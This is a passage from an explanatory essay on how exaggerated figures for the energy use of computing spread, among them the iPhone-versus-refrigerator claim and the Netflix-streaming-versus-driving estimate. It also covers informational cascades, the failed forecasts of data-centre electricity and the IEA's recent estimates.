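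The sentence is wrong even on these numbers. The networks account for 600 kWh, which is less than two refrigerators use, and with the tablet included, the total only equals what the refrigerators use.

Most journalists printed a different number anyway. It came from *Bracing for the Cloud*, a post by the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group that had picked up Mills's report. The post put the average iPhone's electricity use at 361 kWh a year, compared with 322 kWh for a medium-sized refrigerator. Max Luke, a policy associate at the institute, had calculated the iPhone figure by multiplying 19 GB of data a year (1.58 GB a month) by about 19 kWh per gigabyte.

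An error in the post makes the copying easy to trace. The post describes 361 kWh as the sum of wireless connections, data use and battery charging, but its own arithmetic shows that 361 kWh is for data alone, and that connections and charging bring the total to 388. The Week's *Your iPhone uses more energy than a refrigerator*, the International Business Times and Time's *The Surprisingly Large Energy Footprint of the Digital Economy* all gave 361 as the combined total and credited the number to Mills. The three outlets are very unlikely to have made the same mistake independently in nearly the same words.

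Time later added an update that credited the calculation to Luke and admitted that it used "the very high end" of the estimates. The magazine noted that a phone would account for only 4.6 kWh a year using the lowest data use in the same survey and 2 kWh per gigabyte. The article still opened with the claim that the iPhone probably used more energy than the refrigerator.

### What was wrong with the iPhone figure

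Newer generations of mobile network used far less energy per gigabyte. In *Does Your iPhone Use As Much Electricity As A Fridge?*, Koomey (2013) cited Swedish measurements of 37 kWh per gigabyte for second-generation (2G) networks and 2.9 kWh for 3G. An Australian research centre put the figure for 4G at 0.4 to 0.8 kWh. People with faster networks also use far more data, so an analyst has to take the energy per gigabyte and the amount of data used from the same generation.

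Luke's figure of 19 kWh per gigabyte came from a consultancy's report for the mobile industry and appears to be an average for 2G and 3G networks, many of them in developing countries. Koomey could not find the number in the document the consultancy cited. Luke's figure for data use, 1.58 GB a month, was the average for Verizon's iPhone customers, the heaviest users in a survey that covered only about 100 iPhones, most of them probably on 4G. At 0.6 kWh per gigabyte, their data would have taken 11 kWh a year. Even on a 3G network, it would have taken about 55 kWh, a sixth of what the refrigerator in his comparison used.

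Mills's inputs were wrong in a different way. His figure of 2.8 GB an hour was Netflix's peak rate for its best picture quality, while Verizon's calculator gave at most 0.35 GB for an hour of video on a phone. He attributed his figure of 2 kWh per gigabyte to the Australian centre. Koomey asked the centre's lead researcher, who could not work out how anyone had derived that number from the centre's report.

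To anyone who compared only the totals, the two calculations nevertheless seemed to support each other, and Luke told *Time* that Mills had confirmed his. Mills's figure for data was nearly eight times Luke's, but his figure for energy per gigabyte was about a tenth of Luke's, so the totals were fairly close, at about 300 and 361 kWh.

Koomey's own estimate was 61 kWh a year, which he called almost certainly too high. It included 7.2 kWh for running the network and 3.6 kWh for making the network equipment. The other 50 kWh was for manufacturing the phone. He had no good source for that figure, so he used half of Mills's figure for a tablet.

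The correction itself overstated Mills's error. In a short summary in *The electricity used by iPhones and refrigerators, take two*, Koomey wrote that Mills had overestimated the electricity associated with an iPhone by at least a factor of 18. Mills was badly wrong, but Koomey's calculation supports a factor of only about 11, since Mills's estimate for the phone was 700 kWh and Koomey's was 61 kWh. The factor of 18 comes from comparing Koomey's estimate with the electricity used by two typical new refrigerators, at about 550 kWh each.

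Mills replied in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Bottom Line on iPhones vs. Refrigerators*. He left out the energy for making network equipment, "for the sake of simplicity", added a little for data centres and arrived at 415 kWh, or roughly one efficient refrigerator. He kept the figure of 2.8 GB an hour and argued that the average user will eventually use as much as heavy users do today, but this is a forecast, and the original claim was about the present.

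As a cross-check, he also divided the roughly 1,000 TWh that global computing and communications used each year by three billion connected devices, which gives about 330 kWh each. The division is correct, but the average includes desktop computers and everything else on the network, so it can't show that a phone uses close to that amount.

Journalists could have learned all this without investigating it themselves. By 19 August 2013, Koomey's *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die* had provided an annotated list of the main documents from the first dispute. The same day, Elmer-DeWitt's (2013) *Does an iPhone really burn more coal than a refrigerator?*, published in *Fortune*, cited an EPRI figure of 41 cents a year for charging an iPhone 5. But that figure covers only charging, which Mills had always excluded.

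*Separating Fact From Fiction* (Koomey, 2014) attributes the spread mostly to journalism. News organisations want new stories quickly, few can afford specialist reporters, and careful refutations take so long that the subject is no longer news when they appear. This explanation fits the facts, but it is one participant's view, and Koomey does not compare the claim with others that failed to spread.

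### How sensible people can settle on a wrong answer

Carelessness explains a good deal of this, but mistakes can spread without it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that people who reason perfectly can all end up copying a mistake. They called this an *informational cascade*. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year and called it *herding*.

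Suppose people decide one after another whether to accept a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each can also see what everyone before them decided, but not the evidence they had. They all want to be right, and anyone who finds the case evenly balanced follows their own evidence.

The first person follows her own evidence, so the second can work out what it was from her decision. If his own evidence matches hers, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts with hers, the two pieces cancel out and he goes with his own. So his decision also reveals his evidence.

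If the first two people agree, the third has two pieces of evidence on one side and at most one on the other, so she should follow them whatever her own evidence suggests. Others therefore can't infer her evidence from her decision, and everyone after her is in the same position she was.

The chance that the first two are both right is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. In the other 42% of cases they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third person starts afresh. A cascade will form sooner or later, and the chance that it is a wrong one is

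0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 16%.

Having more followers does not make the group more accurate. When 101 people decide one after another, they are wrong about one time in six, because nearly all of their evidence goes unused. If they pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in ten thousand tries.

The result depends on what people do when the evidence is balanced. In the 1992 paper, they toss a coin, so the second person's decision reveals less, and wrong cascades form about 25% of the time.

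A respected first speaker makes matters worse. If the first person's evidence is slightly better than everyone else's, say 71% accurate against 70%, the second person should defer to her. Everyone after that does the same, so the whole group is wrong 29% of the time. This may be the closest the model comes to explaining how a magazine like *Forbes* helped spread the claim.

### Where the model fits, and where it doesn't

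The banks fit this pattern fairly well. Five of them published within five months, and each could see what others had already printed. *Energy Markets* is direct evidence of copying, since its editorial repeated Banc of America's version of Huber and Mills's claim.

The model assumes that everyone starts with evidence of their own, but most of the people who repeated the 13% figure probably had none. A reporter on deadline had not measured a computer's electricity use, and so had no evidence to set aside. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) discusses versions of the model in which people must spend time or money to get evidence, and these produce even more copying. They seem to describe journalism better, because a reporter can repeat a figure immediately but needs an afternoon to check it.

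People in the model also can't see one another's reasons. In a version where they can see one another's evidence, they eventually settle on the right answer. Mills had published his reasons, so anyone could have read his assumptions and seen that they included a 1,000-watt PC. The failure in 2000 was partly that people didn't check. By the time a newspaper was crediting "industry figures", readers no longer knew where to find the assumptions.

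In the cascade model, people know that those who joined a cascade added no information, so the thousandth follower is no more confident than the third. But readers of the press in 2000 could not see who had copied whom, so someone who came across the figure in *USA Today*, *Fortune* and a bank's report could easily have counted them as three independent confirmations.

The claim also never changes in the model. People can accept or reject it, but they can't alter it, for example by turning 8% and 13% into a range or presenting manufacturing losses as national losses.

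The model predicts that cascades break easily. However many people have joined, each decision still depends on the evidence of the first few, so one new piece of public evidence can be enough to make the next person reconsider. In long laboratory games, few cascades last to the end, partly because some players follow their own evidence when the theory implies they should follow the others.

One company behaved as the model predicts. In the autumn of 2000, a major manufacturer of power generators was considering changing its strategy because it expected electricity demand to grow faster. A brief explanation of the measured data made it more cautious. However, the model assumes that everyone hears the new evidence. The manufacturer heard it directly, but *Newsweek* was still giving its readers the 15% figure in May 2002, more than two years after the memo.

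## How did half an hour of streaming come to equal a four-mile drive?

Mills published a table that others could check, but the best-known number about video streaming began as mental arithmetic during an interview. On 28 October 2019 the news agency AFP published *Chill your Netflix habit, climate experts say* (Donovan, 2019), which reported that watching a half-hour show would cause emissions of 1.6 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, the same as driving 3.9 miles. (Carbon dioxide equivalent counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) Donovan attributed the figure to Maxime Efoui Hess of The Shift Project, a French think tank that promotes a post-carbon economy.

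The think tank explained the number eight months later. According to *Did The Shift Project really overestimate the carbon footprint of online video?* (Efoui Hess and Geist, 2020), the journalist asked how much energy 30 minutes of video uses, and a member of staff worked out an answer in his head from a spreadsheet. The paper doesn't name him, but AFP had named Efoui Hess. The staff member's colleagues had built the spreadsheet to estimate the electricity use of all the world's online video, so it was unsuited to a question about one show, and it also contained a unit error.

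### From any show to Netflix

The 1.6 kg figure was meant as an average for all online video. But AFP's headline was about Netflix, and the New York Post, CBC, Yahoo and other outlets repeated the figure as Netflix's footprint. PolitiFact quotes a tweet in which the website Big Think equated 30 minutes of Netflix with a drive of almost four miles.

The source given for the claim also changed. Vice's *Binging Less Netflix Isn’t Going to Stop Climate Change* credited it to a report published in 2018. Krosofsky (2021), in *Are Netflix and Other Streaming Services Bad for the Environment?*, called it the conclusion of a study by Efoui Hess and cited the New York Post.

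Even George Kamiya, the analyst who did most to debunk the number, seems to have got its origin wrong. Kamiya, who later co-wrote the review of data-centre studies, was then at the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body unconnected with the American EIA. In *Factcheck*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief, Kamiya (2020) traced the figure to The Shift Project's July 2019 report on online video. According to the think tank, that report did not contain the 1.6 kg figure, though it did supply other numbers that the press was quoting, such as a total of more than 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for streaming in 2018.

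### Three megabits or three megabytes

The Shift Project assumed that an average online video runs at 3 megabits per second, or 1.35 GB an hour. The spreadsheet used 3 megabytes per second instead. A byte is eight bits, so the result was eight times as high, at 10.8 GB an hour. Kamiya puts an hour of high-definition video at 3 GB and an hour of 4K, the sharpest format in common use, at 7 GB, so the spreadsheet's figure for an average video was about 50% higher than his figure for 4K.

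Nearly all the electricity in the model depended on the amount of data, so the result was also about eight times too high. The model gave 6.1 kWh for an hour of video, but the think tank's own assumptions should have given 0.77 kWh. With electricity that emits 519 g per kWh, half an hour of video produces 1.6 kg of emissions using the first figure and 0.2 kg using the second. At the same emissions per mile, the equivalent drive falls from 3.9 miles to half a mile.

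### Ten times too high after the correction

Kamiya found the unit error in February 2020, and he also disputed most of the other inputs. His revised analysis at the end of that year put an hour of Netflix at about 0.077 kWh, a tenth of The Shift Project's corrected figure. By that estimate, the original figure was about 80 times too high, with a factor of eight coming from the unit error and a factor of ten from the other inputs.

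| For one hour of video | Shift Project, original | Shift Project, corrected | Kamiya, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (GB) | 10.8 | 1.35 | 1.9 |
| Data centres (kWh) | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Networks (kWh) | 5.3 | 0.66 | 0.018 |
| Viewing devices (kWh) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| Total (kWh) | 6.1 | 0.77 | 0.077 |

The published totals don't come with this breakdown. The network figures for The Shift Project use the 0.488 kWh per gigabyte that Efoui Hess and Geist give for its model, and the data-centre figures are what remains after subtracting networks and devices. The last column divides Kamiya's total using his percentages.

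Kamiya concluded that The Shift Project had overestimated the energy intensity of data centres by a factor of about 35 and that of networks by a factor of about 50. These factors seem to be for energy per gigabyte. He assumed more gigabytes per hour, so the factors per viewing hour are smaller, at about 25 and 37.

For data centres, he divided the electricity that Netflix reported using by the hours its subscribers watched. The result is, if anything, too high, because Netflix's total includes its offices and studios. For networks, he objected that The Shift Project had assumed a third of the data travelled over mobile networks, at 0.9 kWh per gigabyte. In Netflix's data, the mobile share was below 10%, and recent studies of 4G networks had found 0.1 to 0.2 kWh per gigabyte. Much of the think tank's model came from a 2015 projection of computing's energy use that later work had substantially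 revised.

The Shift Project's figure for viewing devices, by contrast, was about four times too low. The think tank assumed that people watched half of all video on phones and half on laptops, but Netflix had reported that 70% of its viewing was on televisions. A 50-inch television uses about five times as much electricity as a laptop and 100 times as much as a phone. The screen accounts for 72% of the electricity in Kamiya's estimate but less than 2% in The Shift Project's.

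### Comparing the figure with what Netflix uses

The corrected figure also looks too high when compared with Netflix's reported energy use, though the comparison needs some care. Kamiya multiplied 167 million subscribers by two hours a day and 0.77 kWh an hour, which gives about 94 TWh a year. Netflix reported using 0.45 TWh in 2019, about 200 times less.

That comparison mixes two system boundaries. The 94 TWh includes telephone companies' networks and viewers' screens, whose electricity Netflix does not pay for. Kamiya's own 0.077 kWh would come to 9.4 TWh by the same multiplication, 20 times what Netflix reported, but that gap is not evidence against his estimate. Only the data-centre part of the 94 TWh can fairly be compared with Netflix's figure. At 0.10 kWh an hour, it comes to about 12 TWh, which is still 27 times too high. The network part comes to 80 TWh, which would mean that one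 company's customers accounted for almost a third of the 250 TWh used by all the world's data networks.

Kamiya applied a similar check to a claim about "Despacito", a 2017 hit. The British television programme *Dispatches* had reported that seven billion YouTube views of the song used 900 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That is 0.13 kWh per view, or 1.66 kWh per viewing hour, about as much as 15 large televisions use in an hour. People watch more than a billion hours of YouTube a day, so at this rate YouTube would use over 600 TWh a year. All the world's data centres and data networks used about 450 TWh. Viewers' own screens can't account for the difference, because more than 70% of YouTube viewing is on phones and tablets, which use little electricity.

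This check is more convincing than the one for Netflix because the 450 TWh covers everyone's equipment and everything it carries. It needs only a viewing total and one multiplication, so a programme's researchers could have done it in a few minutes.

An academic estimate was even less accurate than these two. Marks and others calculated in 2020 that 35 hours of high-definition video emit 2.68 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 77 kg an hour. Kamiya put this at more than 2,100 times his own figure. To emit that much using electricity with average carbon emissions, an hour of video would have to use about 160 kWh, as much as an American household uses in five or six days.

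### The Shift Project's reply

Efoui-Hess and Geist accepted that the 1.6 kg figure was wrong and thanked Kamiya for publishing his sources. They pointed out that he could find the error only because the think tank had put its spreadsheet online. In their defence, they mainly argued that the mistake had almost no effect on the totals in their reports.

This is true because the two calculations ran in opposite directions. The member of staff answering AFP's question converted a length of time into gigabytes, so the error inflated the data and the network energy eightfold. The calculation in the reports started with published figures for worldwide video traffic in gigabytes and multiplied them by energy per gigabyte. It used the faulty conversion only to turn gigabytes into viewing hours, in order to estimate the electricity used by screens. Since screens made up so little of the total, the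 error made it only about 1% too low, and the think tank's tests of the model did not reveal the mistake.

But the defence works only if screens use a negligible amount of electricity, which Kamiya disputes. If screens account for 72% of the electricity, a model that counts them for only an eighth of the viewing hours misses almost two-thirds of the total.

The reports' totals also depend on the energy used by networks and data centres, and they are contested, although Efoui Hess and Geist say nobody contests them. If all 300 million tonnes came from electricity, at 519 g per kWh, streaming would have used about 580 TWh in 2018. That is more than the 450 TWh the IEA estimated for data centres and networks handling all kinds of traffic. The Shift Project estimated nearly 1,000 TWh for the same equipment, and noted that other estimates were also higher than the IEA's. For data centres alone,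 the IEA estimated 198 TWh, the French group GreenIT about 300, the German Borderstep Institute about 400 and The Shift Project about 500. The 300 million tonnes may well be too high, but it is much less wrong than the figure given to AFP.

Efoui Hess and Geist also wrote that the unit error explained nearly 90% of the gap between their figure and Kamiya's. They calculated this by subtraction, since correcting the error removes 1.4 kg from a gap of just over 1.5 kg. But correcting any eightfold error removes seven-eighths of the original number, so the result would have been close to 90% however bad the other inputs were. The corrected figure was still four to seven times Kamiya's estimate at the time, and 11 times his later one.

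They argued that a gap of that size was normal, since Kamiya's own results varied by a factor of 32, from 0.037 kWh an hour for low-resolution video on a phone with Wi-Fi to 1.2 kWh for 4K video on a phone over 4G. That spread reflects differences between viewing situations and is a poor measure of how uncertain the average is. Kamiya's range for the average was 0.12 to 0.24 kWh, a factor of two. When quoting that range, Efoui Hess and Geist made a small unit error, twice giving his emissions for half an hour as emissions for an hour.

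Their corrected figure of 0.4 kg an hour matches a peer-reviewed 2014 study, which found 0.42 kg for American streaming in 2011. Networks and data centres had become far more efficient by 2018, so the match suggests that the corrected figure is out of date.

The reply's strongest point is that a low impact per video does not make the total low when video accounts for nearly 80% of the world's data traffic and keeps growing. Even at Kamiya's 0.077 kWh an hour, Netflix viewing uses as much electricity in a year as 900,000 American households. Kamiya agreed that growth should be monitored, and noted that Netflix's own electricity use rose 84% in 2019 while its subscriptions rose 20%.

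Simon Fraser University's *Why did the International Energy Association attack The Shift Project?* concedes that some of his criticism of the model is justified, but objects that he looked only at Netflix rather than all streaming. He chose Netflix because the headlines were about it. Including YouTube would probably lower the average per hour, since many of its viewers watch on small screens.

### How quickly networks improved

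When Efoui Hess and Geist replaced the network figure in their corrected model, 0.488 kWh per gigabyte, with Kamiya's original figure of 0.058, the result fell within his range. The remaining disagreement was therefore almost entirely about how much energy networks use per gigabyte.

Aslan, Mayers and colleagues (2017) had already published some of the best evidence on that point in *Electricity Intensity of Internet Data Transmission*. They reviewed 14 studies with estimates ranging from 0.004 to 136 kWh per gigabyte. They first adjusted every estimate to the same system boundary, which included the core of the internet and the lines to people's homes but excluded data centres, home routers and users' devices. This alone reduced the 136 kWh, an estimate for the year 2000, to about 7. They then set criteria for a representative estimate, and five studies met them. One criterion was that the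 estimate cover a whole national network, including the old equipment still in service.

| Year | kWh per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 6.5–7.1 |
| 2006 | 0.65–0.71 |
| 2010 | 0.16 |
| 2012 | 0.14 |
| 2015 | 0.023 |

They also updated the 2012 figure, which came from the British network operator BT, and got 0.06 kWh for 2015. Across all the estimates, energy per gigabyte halved about every two years and fell by a factor of about 170 between 2000 and 2015. The trend is based on only a few estimates and covers only fixed lines in developed countries, but it is much steeper than the 10 to 15% annual decline that The Shift Project used. Over eight years, halving every two years cuts energy per gigabyte to a sixteenth, compared with roughly a third at the think tank's rate.

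Two more halvings would bring the 0.06 kWh per gigabyte down to 0.015 by 2019. This is only a rough guide, because Aslan and colleagues warn against extrapolating from past trends alone. At that rate, the 1.9 GB in an hour of Netflix would take about 0.03 kWh, compared with 0.66 kWh in The Shift Project's corrected model. Using an up-to-date figure per gigabyte therefore removes most of the error.

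### Why gigabytes are a poor measure for streaming

Energy use does not rise in proportion to data, so multiplying gigabytes by even an up-to-date average repeats the mistake that Masanet illustrated with a half-full train. Malmodin's *Just measure IT!* (2023) supports his point with measurements of the electronics in a four-person Swedish household. The fibre modem and Wi-Fi router together drew about 12.7 W all day, and streaming and other ordinary use added 0.1 to 0.2 W. Downloading a game at more than 180 GB an hour added 0.3 W over a cable and 2.5 to 5.5 W over Wi-Fi. The main television drew about 140 W.

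He also cites measurements of a network switch, a box that connects several lines. With two lines carrying little traffic, it drew 33.5 W and passed 9 GB an hour, which is 3.7 watt-hours per gigabyte. With ten busy lines, it drew 36.6 W and passed 3,580 GB an hour, which is 0.01 watt-hours per gigabyte. Power rose by 9%, while energy per gigabyte fell by a factor of more than 300.

Malmodin works for Ericsson, which sells network equipment, and he measured only one home. But operators' own electricity totals, which come to about 49 kWh a year for each fixed broadband line in Sweden, support the same conclusion. Malmodin calculated that this household's newer fibre line used about 35 kWh a year, counting its share of the local equipment and the core network. The home's modem and main router used another 111 kWh. The family downloaded 400 to 1,000 GB a month. Even at 0.15 kWh per gigabyte,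 the lowest of the network intensities Kamiya found in The Shift Project's model, that much data would take 720 to 1,800 kWh a year.

A time-based figure avoids this problem by assigning the roughly constant power of a connection to the people using it, hour by hour. Kamiya switched to this method in his revision, drawing on a 2020 paper by Malmodin. His figure of 0.018 kWh per viewing hour equals 18 W, close to the combined 17 W drawn by the Swedish household's modem, router and share of the outside network.

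The method leaves out the power that the connection draws while nobody is using it, a weakness Aslan and colleagues had identified in an earlier study. If a household used its connection only for two hours of Netflix a day, all the electricity the connection used in 24 hours should count towards those two hours. The network would then account for about 0.2 kWh per viewing hour. Adding the screen and data centre gives 0.26 kWh, more than three times Kamiya's estimate but a third of The Shift Project's corrected one.

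Mobile networks are a partial exception. In slides for the engineers who set internet standards, Manner argues that "cellular is different", because radio capacity is limited and operators plan around the volume of data. Heavier use also matters in the long run on other networks, because operators build them for the busiest hour of the evening. *Energy consumption of data transfer* rejects using energy per gigabyte to predict the effect of changing habits, but its model still finds that higher video resolution increases total energy use. *Network energy use not directly proportional to data volume* (Mytton, Lundén and Malmodin, 2024) made the case against simple proportionality in a peer-reviewed journal.

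### Kamiya's revision and later figures

The change of method cut Kamiya's central estimate from 82 g of carbon dioxide an hour to 36 g. Carbon Brief published the revision on 25 November 2020, and the IEA updated *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020) on 11 December. Both put a dated note near the top with the old and new values. By the new estimate, half an hour of Netflix emits 18 g, about as much as driving 100 metres. In February Kamiya had advised viewers to choose lower resolutions, smaller screens and Wi-Fi, but in the revised version he recommended only smaller screens.

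Koomey had come close to this result before either version appeared. In January 2020, after the BBC asked him to look into the claim, he put the emissions from half an hour of streaming at less than 20 g and "probably much less" in *Go ahead and watch a movie on Netflix!* (Koomey, 2020).

In 2021 the Carbon Trust, a British climate organisation, estimated 55 g an hour for Europe in a study that Netflix funded, according to TV Technology's *Streaming's Carbon Footprint*. Netflix had an interest in a low number, but this one is about 50% higher than Kamiya's, even though European electricity is cleaner than the world average. Fraunhofer FOKUS (2024), a German research institute, considers the published estimates virtually impossible to compare because their methods and assumptions differ so much. Such differences could explain the gap between 36 g and 55 g, but not the gap between those estimates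 and the original claim, which works out at 3,200 g an hour.

More recent data suggest that networks' energy efficiency is still improving, but more slowly. Analysys Mason's *Telco energy consumption keeps rising* (2026) reports that telecoms operators used 44% less energy per unit of traffic in 2024 than in 2021. That is a fall of about 18% a year, or a halving every three and a half years, which is closer to The Shift Project's 10 to 15% than to the earlier trend. The operators' total energy use still rose.

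Researchers have not settled on one method. *Assessing the Carbon Footprint of Virtual Meetings* (2026) still multiplies data by energy per gigabyte, and lists 0.26 kWh per gigabyte for Belgian 4G in 2020, above the range Kamiya used. *Incentivising green video streaming through a 2-tier subscription model with carbon-aware rewards* (2026) avoids such averages because they can overestimate, and counts only the extra watts that a stream adds. This method suits questions about one viewer's choice, but it omits the network's constant power use. *Hot Games* (2026), a study of video games, takes the Carbon Trust's 2021 figure of 27 g an hour for delivering a video stream and applies it to games played over the internet, which need considerably more bandwidth.

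## Why did forecasts of runaway computing energy fail, and what changed when demand rose?

An outdated figure for energy per gigabyte distorts a forecast more than it distorts an estimate of one evening's streaming, because the error in a forecast grows every year. Forecasters have often taken computing's current electricity use, multiplied it by the expected growth in data traffic, and subtracted a few per cent a year for better efficiency.

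In every row of the table, traffic grows tenfold in eight years, roughly as internet traffic did between 2010 and 2018. Only the assumption about efficiency differs.

| Yearly fall in energy per gigabyte | Energy per gigabyte after eight years | Total energy after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 times as much |
| 5% | 66% | 6.6 times |
| 10% | 43% | 4.3 times |
| 15% | 27% | 2.7 times |
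| 25% | 10% | No change |

If a forecaster assumes that the energy used per unit of traffic falls by 5% a year when it actually falls by 25%, the forecast of total energy use will be 6.6 times too high after 8 years and 44 times too high after 16, even if the traffic forecast is perfect.

### Half the world's electricity by 2030

The best-known forecast of this kind came from two researchers at the Swedish arm of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, Andrae and Edler (2015) added up the electricity needed to make and run data centres, networks and consumer devices, including televisions. They projected that all this would take 8% of the world's electricity in 2030 in their best case and 51% in their worst. The worst case came to about 31,000 TWh, one and a half times what the whole world used in 2010.

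Andrae and Edler put data-centre traffic in 2010 at 1,400 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and energy use at about 0.14 kWh per gigabyte, which gives roughly 200 TWh. In their worst case, traffic grows 111-fold by 2030, while energy per gigabyte falls by 5% a year, to 36% of its starting value. Electricity use therefore grows 40-fold, to about 7,900 TWh. In their best case, traffic grows 57-fold and energy per gigabyte falls by 15% a year until 2021. After that, it falls by only 5% a year in every scenario, because they expected progress in chips to slow down. Electricity use in the best case reaches about 1,100 TWh.

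Small differences in the yearly rate had an even larger effect on mobile networks, which use 34 TWh in 2030 in the best case and 2,800 TWh in the worst, about 80 times as much. Part of the gap comes from traffic, but most comes from assuming that efficiency improves by 10% a year before 2022 rather than 30%.

The 5% annual improvement assumed for data centres and fixed networks was close to a target of about 6% that Verizon, an American operator, had set for its own network. But Andrae and Edler also cited Telecom Italia, whose networks and data centres had improved by more than 22% a year. They knew that much faster progress was possible, and used a rate that high only for mobile networks.

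They did check whether people could generate as much mobile traffic as the worst case required. They assumed that a tenth of mobile devices in 2030 would be tablets showing 3D video in 8K, a format far sharper than 4K, for an hour and a half a day. With similar assumptions for other devices, they reached 89% of the worst-case traffic. This shows that the traffic was conceivable, but is little evidence that it was likely.

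### From worst case to forecast

Andrae and Edler doubted their own worst case. They called it "exorbitant, however not totally unrealistic" for data centres, and thought costs would probably prevent it. They considered it highly likely that electricity use would end up between the best case and the middle one, which they labelled "expected". But the abstract, which is all that many people read of a paper, omits this judgement and gives percentages only from the worst case.

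Andrae later published an update, which the industry website The Electricity Forum covered in a news story titled *‘Tsunami of data’ could consume one fifth of global electricity by 2025*. In the story, the 20% figure depends on efficiency not improving dramatically, but the headline leaves out that condition.

In 2021 journalists at the trade publication DatacenterDynamics came across claims that data centres and communications could use 8% or even 20% of the world's electricity by 2030. They thought these figures were too high and traced them to Andrae, who agreed. He had lowered his predictions since 2015, but people were still quoting the old ones out of context.

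Low scenarios attract much less attention. In the best case of an earlier forecast by Corcoran and Andrae, such technology's share of world electricity use fell from 7.4% in 2012 to 6.9% in 2017.

Andrae still disagreed with his critics about efficiency. In *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, he reasonably objected that other researchers overestimated future savings and assumed that chips would keep improving forever.

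### Ten times the traffic, 6% more electricity

No government or agency compiles official statistics on the electricity used by the world's data centres, so researchers have to model it. Bottom-up studies take a lot of work and appear only every few years, so in between, people extrapolate from the last one.

In 2020 a group that included Masanet and Koomey published a bottom-up study in *Science*. *How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) summarised the results. Between 2010 and 2018, internet traffic grew more than tenfold, storage capacity 25-fold, and the number of applications running on servers more than sixfold. Yet data centres' electricity use rose only about 6%, to 205 TWh, or 1% of the world's total.

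So electricity per gigabyte of internet traffic fell by about 25% a year, as shown in the last row of the table. Andrae and Edler used a broader measure that included traffic inside data centres, which grew more slowly. By that measure, electricity per gigabyte fell by about 19% a year, still faster than the 15% in their best case.

Masanet and Lei give three reasons the forecasts failed. Servers and drives became more efficient. Software let one server run many applications, so fewer machines stood idle. Companies moved their work from small server rooms to huge data centres with much better cooling. Extrapolating from traffic misses the second and third changes almost completely, because they changed how people used the equipment.

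A reliable total also makes other claims easy to test. One popular claim was that data centres emit as much carbon dioxide as aviation, which emits about 900 billion kg a year. Dividing that by the 205 billion kWh of electricity that data centres use in a year gives 4.4 kg per kWh. A coal-fired power station emits only about 1 kg per kWh, so the claim would be several times too high even if every data centre ran on coal.

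### Four pitfalls

Koomey and Masanet drew general lessons from these failures in *Does not compute*, a 2021 commentary in the journal *Joule*. UC Santa Barbara lists the four pitfalls they identified:

- **Oversimplifying.** All models simplify, but one that leaves out improvements in data centres will overestimate their growth.
- **Treating traffic as energy.** Masanet's half-full train illustrates this one.
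- **Projecting too far ahead.** Masanet thinks projections for computing are inaccurate beyond a few years, whereas planners of power grids routinely look decades ahead.
- **Generalising from one part.** Cloud companies' electricity use rose quickly in the 2010s, but that of traditional data centres fell as customers left them.

The digital currency Bitcoin illustrates the third pitfall, which can make forecasts err in either direction. Koomey and Masanet note that few people could have predicted, five years earlier, how much processing power would go into "mining" it, the competitive computation that secures the currency. A forecast made before the boom would have been far too low. But they also warn against extending such early growth far into the future. Even present use is uncertain. The US Department of Energy's estimate for all cryptocurrency mining in 2024 ranges from 0.6 to 2.3% of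 American electricity.

The mistakes in the list mostly produce numbers that are too high, and Koomey (2021), in *Our new article published today in Joule*, introduced them as causes of exaggeration. But his main lesson, that the effect of growing traffic depends on how fast efficiency improves, also means that electricity use will rise if efficiency improves more slowly than demand grows.

### The end of the plateau

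The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Their use grew by 6% in the eight years to 2018, then more than doubled in the next seven. In 2025 alone it rose by 17%, and by 50% in data centres built mainly for AI.

The equipment had changed. The power density of AI servers increased 11-fold between 2020 and 2025. *The Carbon Cost of the Internet?* (Masanet, 2026), a set of slides for a talk, puts a large data centre at about 70 MW before the AI boom and 1,000 MW after it. Some of the energy savings of the 2010s were also hard to repeat, since a company can move out of an inefficient server room only once.

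The 2015 scenarios can now be compared with what happened. The 2015 paper doesn't give yearly totals for data centres, so the figures below come from applying its efficiency rates to traffic that grows steadily between its 2010 and 2030 values.

| World's data centres (TWh) | Best case | Expected case | Worst case | Later estimate or projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 190 | 200 | 200 | 193 (Masanet and Lei) |
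| 2018 | 260 | 480 | 870 | 205 (Masanet and Lei) |
| 2025 | 540 | 1,300 | 3,200 | 485 (IEA) |
| 2030 | 1,100 | 3,000 | 7,900 | 950 (IEA projection) |

Andrae and Edler's worst case was more than six times too high by 2025. The outcome they thought likely, halfway between their best and expected cases, was too high by a factor of about two. Their best case, which hardly anyone quoted, was only about 10% too high.

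The forecast growth rates look better if the comparison starts in 2018. Actual electricity use grew 2.4-fold from 2018 to 2025, compared with 2.1-fold in the best case and 2.7-fold in the expected case. The forecasts went wrong mainly by missing the plateau before 2018.

Projecting the plateau forward would have been just as bad a mistake. Continuing the 6% growth from 2010 to 2018 at the same pace would have given a forecast of about 216 TWh for 2025, less than half the actual figure. Masanet and Lei warned in 2020 that demand, particularly from AI, might soon outpace efficiency, and that energy use could then grow steeply later in the decade. Their study refuted claims about past energy use and gave no grounds for expecting growth to stay small.

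### How much will data centres use in 2030?

The IEA's central projection of 950 TWh would be about 3% of the world's electricity. In November 2026 the agency put the figure at roughly 1,000 TWh. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) explains that this number comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which explores where governments' current policies would lead. Kitson (2026) writes in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that consumption "will reach" that level, without mentioning a scenario. The difference is small here because the scenario is moderate, but Andrae's numbers were also repeated without their conditions.

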